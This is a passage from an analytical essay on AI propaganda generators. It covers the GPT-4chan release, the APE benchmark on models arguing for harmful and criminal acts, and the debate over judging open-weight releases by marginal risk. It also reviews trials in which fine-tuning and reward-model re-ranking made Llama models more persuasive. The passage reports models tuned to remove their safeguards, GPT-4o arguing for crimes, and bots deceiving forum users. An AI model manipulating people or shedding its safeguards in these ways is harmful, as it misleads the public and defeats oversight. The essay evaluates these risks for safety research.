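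Someone could have tested Kilcher's claim that GPT-J was just as capable by prompting GPT-J with a few sample posts and counting how many of its replies would have passed on the board. Neither Kilcher nor the critics whom The Gradient quotes offered such a comparison. *Automated Trolling*, an academic essay on the case, notes that both GPT-J and the collection of posts were already public. A skilled person could therefore have made a similar model, but that doesn't answer the argument about people who lacked the skill.

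Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, before he released it. The site was building a feature to restrict who could download a model, but it wasn't ready. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first kept the model online, saying that researchers could learn from it and that Kilcher had warned users clearly, but he switched off the tool that let visitors try it in a browser. As criticism grew, the company rushed to release the new restrictions and then blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

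Kilcher argued that GPT-4chan had research value mainly because it beat GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. Kurenkov found this unconvincing. On the multiple-choice part of the test, all these models scored worse than random guessing because they repeated common misconceptions, and tuning may simply have made GPT-4chan's answers more random. He thought the model could help people who build hate-speech detectors, but that Kilcher could have sent it only to researchers who asked.

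The documented harm comes from Kilcher's own bots, which deceived the board's users and added thousands of abusive posts to it. Hundreds of AI researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment. Oakden-Rayner also received transphobic messages after criticising Kilcher, but people sent them, not bots, and Kilcher condemned them. Vice, Mellor and The Gradient did not report any hate campaign that used a downloaded copy, but all three wrote within weeks of the release, and anyone running such a campaign would have had reason to hide it. The case gives much better evidence of the harm Kilcher did with the model than of any harm added by releasing it.

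### Willingness and skill

Compliance is the easiest channel to measure, because the test needs no human readers. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) to measure it. They instruct the model under test to convince a simulated user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who strongly doubts the statement at first. A third model reads the conversation and classifies whether each message attempts to persuade, while a separate check identifies refusals. The 600 statements range from the claim that cake is better than pie to incitement to murder.

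Every model tested tried to persuade on all the harmless topics, and most did so on controversial ones. They differed on the 100 statements urging plainly criminal acts. GPT-4o argued for 59 of them, though it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. The rate ranged from 56 to 74 per cent when different models played the user and the judge, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. The researchers then tuned a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards. Across five kinds of crime, this raised the share of statements it argued for from 48–91 per cent to 93–100 per cent.

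That is a large gain in compliance, but it doesn't show that the tuned copy argued any better, which APE can't measure. When Kowal and colleagues asked the judging model to rate how strongly a message tried to persuade on a 100-step scale, it did no better than chance. They therefore used a yes-or-no rating, on which the judge agreed with human raters 84 per cent of the time.

The two quantities combine roughly as follows:

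expected shift per request = chance of an attempt × average shift when the model attempts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public model attempts half of an operator's requests and shifts opinion by 6 points when it does, for an expected shift of 3 points per request. Tuning could double this by making the model attempt every request or by making its attempts twice as effective. The second gain is worth more to an operator who can already get round some refusals by rewording requests, because rewording doesn't make the model more persuasive.

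*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured both persuasion attempts and changes in belief. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. The APE judge found attempts in 97 per cent of cases when the model argued for the theory and 98 per cent when it argued against. The average change in belief was also similar in size, but it was spread differently across people. Arguing for the theory made many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while arguing against it changed fewer people's beliefs but by a larger amount. The APE scores could not have shown this difference, and would have been just as high if nobody had changed their mind.

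A model's compliance with requests for harmful persuasion can also change quickly from one version to the next. Kowal and colleagues told Google about their results, and *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate at which Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme acts fell by more than 50 percentage points in a newer version. But in a later round of tests, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme ones.

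For a tuned generator, the relevant baseline is the open-weight model it came from, and the gain in compliance depends largely on the topic. In the original tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B almost always refused to argue for trafficking, violence or torture, so a tuned copy that never refused would be far more compliant on those topics. The possible gain is much smaller for conspiracy theories. In a small student replication, Begmuratov (2026) found that four open-weight models attempted between 85 and 100 per cent of 100 conspiracy statements. He also found that the safety training of small models was less reliable in Uzbek, which suggests that a baseline measured in English may not hold in other languages. Most public models already comply with requests for ordinary political propaganda, so tuning would increase compliance there little or not at all.

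### What prompting can supply

The main objection to this view is that an operator can get the same benefits by writing better instructions for the public model. The objection is strong for control, because GPT-3 took on a persona and an ideology from a few examples, and smaller public models can now do something similar. It also has some force for compliance. Münker and Sartori, in *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models* (2026), found that three of seven open-weight models consistently wrote hateful text in response to adversarial prompts, some of it ideologically coherent. But the other four did so less consistently, and an operator who needs thousands of messages may care more about how reliably a model complies than about whether it can comply at all.

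Prompting can also reduce editing, since a clearer brief produces fewer useless drafts. It is less good at reproducing the small habits of real writers, which nobody can fully describe in an instruction. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested this with social media posts and reports that the best detector caught every post that untuned models wrote from a topic alone, even when it was set to wrongly flag few human posts. The posts it caught least often came from a tuned version of GPT-4o. If an operation's accounts survive longer as a result, tuning provides an advantage that a topic and an instruction don't.

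It is harder to settle by argument whether tuning makes a model more persuasive than good instructions would. Instructions can make a model more persuasive, but preference optimisation can draw on thousands of comparisons between stronger and weaker messages, far more than anyone could put in a prompt. Measuring how much this adds requires an experiment that gives the public model good instructions. If the public model received only a bare request, researchers would attribute to tuning gains that a paragraph of instructions could have produced.

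Publishing a tuned generator gives novices little new access if a shared prompt works as well, because a prompt is as easy to copy as a model file and takes no more skill to use. Novices do gain from publication when only the tuned weights provide the benefit, for example when no prompt can reproduce a style or reliably overcome a refusal, because they would otherwise need someone to tune a model for them.

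## The view that comparison with public models is the wrong test

People who disagree about how much danger tuning adds can still agree to measure it by comparing the tuned generator with a public model, but some critics reject this test. They accept that a careful comparison may find only a small difference, but they think this is a poor reason to publish the generator, because the public model may itself be too dangerous to serve as a standard.

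### How small steps add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that text generators cause 100 units of harm a year, and that this total depends on the most harmful model anyone can download. A developer publishes a model that is 10 per cent more harmful than the last one, and the total rises to 110. Another developer compares a new model with that one, finds it 10 per cent more harmful and publishes it too. After ten such releases the total is 100 × 1.1^10, or about 259 units. Every developer could truthfully say that their model was only slightly more harmful than what was already public. Each release also adds more harm than the one before, from 10 units for the first to almost 24 for the tenth.

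The example would overstate the growth if persuasion has a ceiling or if defences improve between releases. But the general worry is widely shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial total even if each looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing new models with existing ones, but they also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

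Small steps are also hard to detect. Suppose the first model shifts opinion by 8 points and its successor by 8.8. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need about 22,000 people per model to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that difference statistically significant. Most developers would run a smaller study and report no significant difference from the public model. After ten such increases of 10 per cent, the effect would be about 21 points, and an experiment would need fewer than 100 people per model to tell the last model from the first.

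OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is a small example of this. The last increase in size brought no significant gain in credibility, but readers rated the largest model's stories 0.84 points higher than those of the model published in May.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, points out that a developer can make any increase in harm look small by splitting it across several releases. If the limit is 5 per cent, a model that is 10 per cent more harmful than the public one fails, but if the developer first publishes an intermediate version, each step is about 4.9 per cent and both models pass. Increases from different developers also add up. In Krueger's example, ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month together raise it by about 10 per cent.

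### The excuse that others already did it

Krueger's main objection is moral. He imagines a laboratory that experiments on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would not become acceptable if its staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless. He thinks "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but that few people would accept it from someone putting lives at risk.

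The analogy with laboratories is weaker than it looks. If accidents at two such laboratories are independent, the chance of at least one is almost 2 per cent a month. The second laboratory therefore adds nearly as much risk as the first, and an accurate estimate of marginal risk would be grounds for rejecting both. But text generators can substitute for one another, so releasing a second may add almost no risk even if it is as dangerous as the first.

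An example from Williams and colleagues fits that situation better. A worker spends his career at five asbestos mines, each run by a company that does nothing to protect him, and exposure at any two of them is enough to give him cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its precautions would not have saved him, because exposure at the other four mines would still have made him ill. Some courts would nonetheless hold all five companies liable.

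Krueger also objects that reasoning from marginal risk discourages cooperation. Suppose five developers would all prefer that nobody published a strong propaganda generator, but each expects the others to publish one. Each concludes that its own release would add little risk, so all five publish. Their estimates were correct given what they expected of one another, but none of them wanted this result. The Grover team's decision to make its largest model public, partly because other large models already were, was somewhat similar.

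This argument is strongest for the most advanced general models. Krueger counts between three and ten companies that make them, few enough to negotiate an agreement. But thousands of people can tune a small public model, and an agreement among some of them would not bind the rest.

### A baseline with or without modern AI

The 2025 workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if it includes the riskiest models already available. In the example above, the tenth model is 159 per cent more harmful than the starting point but 10 per cent more harmful than its predecessor, so the choice of baseline can determine whether the model looks alarming or trivial.

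Calling a 2023 baseline "pre-AI" is imprecise, since ChatGPT was already in wide use by then. This matters more for propaganda than for most misuse because models could already write fluent political prose in 2023. Measuring what AI as a whole has added to propaganda would therefore require a baseline from several years earlier.

The workshop paper finds developers' safety policies inconsistent about the baseline and warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every new model look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep" in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which also describes developers using different baselines in practice. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk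 before safeguards. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. Microsoft considered what a model added to the tools already available, including open-weight models.

A post-AI baseline also gives careless developers influence over careful ones. The Forum notes that when a company releases a risky model, it shifts the baseline for everyone else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, criticises Microsoft's policy for making the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk its rivals tolerate.

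Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them, so a baseline made of open-weight models can only rise. A company that finds its closed model dangerous can switch it off, and the baseline falls again. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore warn developers against justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy." They think using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially.

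People who hold this view still think it can be useful to compare a new language model with others, provided that developers also compare it with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with an internet search. They would allow some detectable increases in misuse risk, but would treat even a small increase as a reason to test further. They also think developers should set their limits low enough to leave a margin for error, especially when releasing open weights.

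### Company clauses about competitors

Several AI companies have written comparison with rivals into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that thirteen organisations had published safety policies by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses were the most explicit. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own once it has judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic reserved a similar right, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In 2023 it had contemplated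 loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments, but it broadened the clause in October 2024.

These policies mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, and the clauses are about safeguards rather than the publication of weights. But a developer who publishes a tuned generator because someone else already has is making the same argument, so the analysis of when that argument holds is useful here too.

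Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay the same, even when the two companies' models are equally capable. Misusers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

All three could fail for a tuned generator. An obscure persuasive model on a hosting site may go unnoticed until a well-known laboratory publishes its own with a paper reporting how well it works. Switching to an existing model may be hard if it needs expensive hardware or is a general model that the user would have to tune. Two generators with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone. For example, an operator could use a general model to research a local dispute and a tuned one to rewrite the results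 in a convincing voice.

Companies also need to know how capable a rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, which is difficult when the rival keeps both secret. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overestimate the rival's model, underestimate its safeguards, and relax its own for no good reason. This is less of a problem when the rival's weights are open, because the company can download the model and test it.

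Even with perfect measurement, the least responsible company could set the standard for all the others. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do mention a European transport rule under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that rule works because regulators have already held existing trains to a standard, which no one has done for the models that people can download.

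Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, though its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's commentary on the rewrite, expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. The concern about other companies is a prediction, so it isn't yet evidence that standards have slipped.

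### What defenders of the comparison reply

Defenders of marginal risk answer that a developer controls only the difference that its own choice makes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that propaganda would cause 40 units of harm in a world without AI, that public models have raised this to 100, and that releasing a tuned generator would raise it to 101. Measured against the world without AI, the added harm would then be 61 units. A rule that allows no more than 50 would forbid the release, but withholding the generator would prevent only 1 unit. The same rule would forbid publishing an exact copy of a public model, even though publishing it would change almost nothing.

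This is a good reply to anyone who treats the no-AI figure as the harm that a release would cause. It is less effective against the charge that each release becomes the excuse for the next, because that is a claim about consequences, and a full estimate of marginal risk ought to include them. Let m be the harm that a release adds directly, and let q be the chance that it leads another developer to publish something they would otherwise have withheld. If the second release adds the same harm and has the same chance of prompting a third, and so on, the total is

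m + qm + q²m + … = m / (1 − q).

If q is 0.5, the true marginal risk is twice the direct harm, and if q is 0.9, it is ten times the direct harm. Nobody knows what q is for tuned generators. It is probably higher for a prominent laboratory than for an unknown hobbyist, and it may be close to zero if other developers would have published anyway. Grover's first release helped others build one of the large public models that later justified Grover's last release, which suggests that q isn't always zero. A developer who compares only the text the two models produce leaves q out.

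A fixed baseline has its own weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies may be unable to keep to a historical standard if their rivals ignore it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If social media platforms dismissed most of their moderators, for example, the harm from propaganda could rise well above its 2023 level without any new model. A no-AI baseline is also difficult to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes first estimating the risk in a scenario without language models, mostly from historical rates and case studies, and then estimating how the models change it. This method is less suited to propaganda than to crimes that leave better records, because much propaganda goes undiscovered.

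Withholding models also has drawbacks. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that restrictions on open models leave users dependent on a few large firms whose systems they cannot inspect or adapt, and that governments should restrict open models only on the basis of confident evidence. It makes an exception for technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use. A propaganda generator would not clearly qualify, because most political persuasion is legal and researchers can use the model to build detectors.

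But the benefits in the commentary come mostly from general-purpose models, and in this case people already have one. If developers count only the harm that a tuned generator adds beyond the public model's, they should count benefits the same way. Kapoor and colleagues, whose framework did much to popularise marginal risk, acknowledge that it doesn't weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks or consider what is lost by not releasing a model. They add that the framework can show where coordination is needed but cannot bring it about.

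### Reporting both figures, or capping the total

One proposed compromise is to report both comparisons. A developer in the series of ten releases could state that the fifth model is 10 per cent more harmful than the fourth and 61 per cent more harmful than the starting point. Readers could then tell whether the first figure is small because the model is weak or because the public models are already dangerous. Anthropic appears to be moving towards this approach. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's periodic risk reports are meant to describe a model's absolute risk candidly even when its marginal risk is small.

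The easiest way to track a tuned generator's cumulative effect is to include the same old model in every persuasion experiment, alongside the newest public one. This would reveal gradual increases in persuasiveness that comparisons between neighbouring models miss, and a developer could no longer hide a large increase by splitting it across several releases. The results would resolve the factual part of the dispute, but two people could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether to publish the model.

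If cumulative risk were capped at 150 units, the fourth release would be allowed because it would bring the total to 146, but the fifth would be blocked because it would bring the total to 161. The cap would stop the growth that step-by-step comparison allows, but it would raise a question of fairness, since the fifth developer would have to withhold a model no worse, relative to its predecessor, than the four already published. If public models had already exceeded the cap when it was adopted, any further increase would be forbidden, however small, and nobody could lower the total by withdrawing weights.

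A shared cap would also need an authority that can bind most developers, because no single developer can know how much of the limit the others have used. AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone by August 2025. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds of this kind. Without such an authority, a developer can still cap the growth of its own models from a fixed starting point, but others may exceed that limit.

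Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose the total harm is intolerable, and a developer knows that withholding its model would prevent almost none of it. People who judge actions by their consequences will see little reason to withhold the model if it has any benefit, but those who think it wrong to contribute to a collective harm will refuse to release it, for much the same reason that some courts would hold every asbestos company liable.

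Anthropic tried to satisfy both with its 2025 clause. The clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival's were weaker, but required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to reduce that risk through regulation. The company could have lowered its safeguards immediately, without waiting for regulation that might never have come.

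## How much persuasion does tuning add at a fixed size?

In the largest experiment that holds model size constant, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increased the shift in opinion by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while re-ranking with a reward model added 2.3 points. A much smaller trial found a clear gain from SFT. Neither trial compared a tuned model with the public version of the same model, so a developer can't use their results directly to estimate the added danger.

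### Four versions of the same model

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for three studies, which *Science* published in December 2025. The models argued for political positions from a list of 707, balanced between left and right. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee.

The second study tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B, in four versions each. One version had no training in persuasion. Another was trained with SFT to imitate conversations that had shifted opinions in the first study. The third used re-ranking, with twelve candidate replies at each turn, and the fourth combined the two methods. The table gives the persuasive effect of each version in percentage points.

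| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| SFT | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Re-ranking | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| SFT and re-ranking | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Averaged over both model sizes, re-ranking added 2.32 points, with a 95 per cent interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.89 to 2.75. SFT added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), so it may have had no effect, and an average gain of a whole point is unlikely. The researchers found no sign that the two methods strengthened each other.

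SFT may have helped the small model more than the large one, which matters because far more people can run a small model. It added 0.79 points to the 8B model without re-ranking but only 0.10 with re-ranking. The average, about 0.45 points, is the best available estimate of how much persuasiveness SFT added to the weights of an 8B model. The published standard errors imply an interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.2 points, so there may have been no gain.

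Re-ranking raised the 8B model's effect from about 6 points to 9, an increase of 51 per cent. In the same study, OpenAI's August 2024 release of GPT-4o scored 8.55. The re-ranked 8B model was therefore about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the previous year, and its 0.4-point lead is well within the range of chance.

### GPT-4o's part in the result

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems." This fairly describes the whole system but is misleading about the small model alone. Llama wrote every word that participants read, but at each turn a reward model selected which of its twelve drafts they saw. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model, which the researchers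 had trained to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, the 8B model scored 6.72, nearly two points below GPT-4o.

The three points from re-ranking depended on a reward model that ran on OpenAI's servers and that OpenAI could switch off. Someone who downloaded the fine-tuned 8B weights would therefore get only what SFT added, probably less than a point.

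It is unclear how well a reward model small enough to download would work. Judging which reply will change a particular person's mind may take as much ability as writing the reply, in which case an 8B reward model would recover only part of the gain. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on what re-ranking can do, because their reward model chose only among replies written to the same instructions, and more varied replies would have given it more to choose from. They conclude that people with limited computing power could use these techniques to build highly persuasive systems, which may be right, but they tested it only with help from GPT-4o.

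### The untuned version was not the public one

Hackenburg and colleagues gave all their open-weight models the same training in ordinary conversation, so that differences between them would reflect size and not each developer's methods. The "base" version in the experiment was therefore a model with this training, not the chat model that Meta publishes. The design was sensible for studying size, but it measured the tuned models' gains against a version that nobody else was using.

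Another result from the same project suggests that the choice matters a great deal. In the first study, the researchers tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B: one they had given their own conversational training, and the chat version Alibaba had released. Their version shifted opinion by 6.26 points and Alibaba's by 8.68. Although the two have the same number of parameters, Alibaba's was 2.4 points more persuasive, a difference slightly larger than the average gain from re-ranking.

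If Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has a similar advantage over the researchers' version, it would score above 8 points without any persuasion training. The fine-tuned version, which scored 6.72, would be less persuasive than a model anyone can already download. One pair of Qwen models is too little evidence to establish how large the advantage is for Llama, but it shows that a gain over a baseline researchers trained themselves may disappear when the public model is used as the baseline instead.

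Re-ranking also added less to the persuasive effect of models that commercial developers had trained. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it added an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that thorough training makes a model's drafts more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between. By that reasoning, re-ranking would probably also add less than three points to the effect of Meta's own chat model.

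### Tuning compared with size and instructions

Larger models were more persuasive. For each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model, its effect rose by 1.59 points on average, or by 1.83 points among the open-weight models with identical conversational training. The second figure gives a way to express a gain from tuning as an equivalent increase in scale:

equivalent increase in computation = 10^(gain ÷ 1.83).

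By this measure, the average gain of 2.32 points from re-ranking equals about 18 times as much computation, and the 0.26 points from SFT equals about 1.4 times as much. In the table, the re-ranked 8B model (8.97) was more persuasive than the plain 405B model (7.64), even though Meta used about 50 times as much computation to train the 405B model as the 8B one.

These results are strong evidence against judging a release by parameter count, as AI21 did with HAIM. But the largest difference that Hackenburg and colleagues found between models of equal size came from an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, not from persuasion training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which they assume to be the same size. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed. Among developers' own models, size had no clear effect, and the March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5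 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

General-purpose training can therefore increase persuasiveness more than any method the researchers designed to increase it. A tuned model that is more persuasive than this year's public model may be less persuasive than the next public model, even if its developer never releases it and nobody else builds a similar one.

Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added almost exactly as much persuasion as re-ranking did on average, and an operator can give that instruction to any public model. The experiment randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions, and some worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. "Deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the other person's views, was about 1.5 points less persuasive.

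The gain from re-ranking came on top of whatever instruction the model had received, so better instructions don't explain it. But the comparison between tuned and untuned versions averages over eight instructions, and an operator would use the best one. The averages don't show whether re-ranking or SFT would add as much to a model that already had the best instruction.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a system could be with the best combination of model, instructions, personalisation and tuning. They used part of the data to predict which combinations would work best, then measured the effect in 500 of the conversations that had used them. The effect averaged 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A well-equipped operator might achieve this, but most of the effect would be available without a tuned generator, since the newer GPT-4o with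 no persuasion training averaged 11.76 points across all eight instructions.

### Accuracy

A model can also become more harmful by misleading people more often while persuading them. To measure this, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

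Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. Re-ranking lowered that share by 2.2 percentage points in the two Llama models. The March 2025 update to GPT-4o, which brought the large gain in persuasiveness, lowered it by 12.5 points. When instructed to use facts, the updated GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

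SFT, by contrast, raised the accurate share by 4.9 percentage points and barely changed persuasiveness. So persuasion tuning doesn't always make a model less truthful, and an assessor who expects it to could misjudge a fine-tuned model in either direction.

The false claims may not be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told the 405B model to invent evidence whenever this would be more convincing than the truth, it was slightly less persuasive than when it was told to use facts, though the difference could be due to chance. This was a weak test of lying, however, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared all their conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive.

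The study attributes much of the models' persuasiveness to the number of claims they make, which explains 44 per cent of the variation between conditions. But the number of claims seems to account for only a small part of the gain from re-ranking. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Re-ranking added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would add about a third of a point, but the gain was 2.32 points. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, such as relevance to what the person had just said.

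### Conversation, static text and the effect after a month

All the tuning results above come from live conversations, but an operator may want only to publish posts. In the first study, some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message shifted opinion by 6.05 points, and the conversation shifted it by about 3 points more. In the third study, conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 3.6 points more than a message did.

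A month later, the researchers asked participants from the first study for their opinions again. The effect of the conversation had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17 points, or 36 per cent of its original size, and that of the static message from 6.05 to 3.00. The advantage of conversation was almost gone, though the later estimates are imprecise. In further conversations with GPT-4o on a wider range of issues, 42 per cent of the effect remained.

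These follow-ups cover only GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it, so nobody knows how long the extra persuasion from tuning lasts. The three points that re-ranking added to the 8B model would shrink to a little over one if they faded in proportion to the rest of the persuasive effect, and to almost nothing if they faded as much as the extra effect of conversation did. A developer who measures opinion only at the end of the session could greatly overstate the lasting difference between a tuned model and a public one.

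### A smaller trial with a different answer

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increased persuasion and that preference optimisation added little more. The study randomly assigned 835 US adults to five groups. Each participant read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court or keep the penny in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after.

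One group read neutral one-sentence statements of the position. The other four read arguments adapted to their age, politics and personal values. GPT-4 wrote the arguments for one of these groups, and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote them for the other three. The three versions came from successive stages of training, starting from a copy of Llama with weakened safeguards. The researchers first tuned it on conspiracy websites, then used SFT on persuasive arguments, and finally used preference optimisation on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments.

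| Source of the text | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama 8B, conspiracy-tuned | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, with persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, with SFT and preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive SFT increased the average change by 73 per cent, a standardised effect of d = 0.30. The group sizes imply a 95 per cent interval for d of about 0.09 to 0.51, so the true gain could be very small or quite substantial. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the p-value was 0.006 and this was one of only three planned comparisons.

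Preference optimisation added d = 0.03, with an interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.24. This is poor evidence that the method doesn't work, because a further gain almost as large as the one from SFT would also fit the data. Dalmiere and colleagues make the same point, and add that they drew the argument pairs from the collection they used for SFT, which may have left the model little more to learn.

For a release decision, the trial's main weakness is that no group read arguments by an untuned Llama 8B. The trial measured the gain from SFT against a model trained to imitate conspiracy websites, and that training may have made the model worse at arguing about the penny. If the untuned model would have scored 0.15, all the tuning together added only about 0.03, and much of the apparent gain from SFT came from repairing earlier damage. If the untuned model would have scored 0.08, the trial understates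 what tuning achieved.

GPT-4 can't substitute for the missing public model because it performed unusually poorly. It did no better than a single neutral sentence, even though the researchers had told it to be persuasive and given it each reader's profile. GPT-4o's static messages, by contrast, had a clear effect in the British study. Arguments from the fine-tuned Llama changed opinions about three times as much as GPT-4's, but GPT-4's weak result makes that difference less remarkable. Something about the texts, the issues or the way the trial measured opinion probably reduced GPT-4's effect, and it isn't clear whether the same problem affected the Llama models.

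The trial has other weaknesses. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister it, which they call an oversight, though they say they settled their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Some of their supplementary estimates put GPT-4 well ahead of the neutral text for a reader with a typical starting opinion, but in the main results the two groups' averages are practically identical. The simple averages are therefore safer to rely on than the claims about which readers were easiest to persuade. And because each stage produced only one model, the trial can't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

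### Why the trials disagree about SFT

The two teams disagree less than it appears, because they report their results in different units. The standard errors in the British study imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points, after adjusting for people's prior opinions. The 8B model's gain of about 0.45 points from SFT is therefore about d = 0.03, with an upper limit of about 0.08, compared with the d = 0.30 that Dalmiere and colleagues report.

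But they averaged each person's change over ten issues before calculating d. Averaging cancels some of the random variation in people's answers, so the spread shrinks and d rises even though nobody's opinion has moved any further. If a person's changes on the ten issues were unrelated, the spread would shrink by a factor of about 3.2 (√10). The gain from SFT on a single issue would then be just under d = 0.1, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.16, which overlaps the British result. If people who changed their minds on one issue tended to do so on the others too, the correction would be smaller and more of the conflict with the British result would remain.

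Percentage points would avoid this problem, but the paper doesn't give the length of its rating scale. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, the gain would equal about 2 points out of 100.

The starting models also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues began with a model that could already hold a conversation and argue for a position when told to. Dalmiere and colleagues began with one that had learned to write like a conspiracy website, and part of its gain from SFT may have come from learning to argue for a given claim. Propagandists can already get that ability from public models, so this part of the gain would add little to the danger of a release.

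The examples the models imitated may also affect how much persuasion tuning adds. The British team used conversations in which people had changed their minds, but some of those people were probably easy to persuade. Imitating such conversations would teach a model little about what persuades everyone else. The French team used written arguments and tested the model on the same task, writing a short argument for a claim. A live conversation is harder to learn by imitation, because the model has to answer objections that may not resemble any in its examples.

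Personalisation is a less likely explanation. Dalmiere and colleagues personalised the texts from all four of their models, so personalisation can't explain the difference between two of them unless SFT made the model better at using the profiles. In the British study, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average.

Of these explanations, the starting model matters most to a developer. If it explains most of the disagreement between the results, SFT may add very little to a capable public model, and the British estimate is the better guide. If the format explains the disagreement, SFT could be more dangerous in models that write posts and articles than in models that chat.

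### Models trained on simulated readers

Two studies from October 2026 compare a public model with the same model after persuasion training, which neither human trial does. However, the readers in these studies are language models instead of people. Both studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes messages and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that earn a reward.

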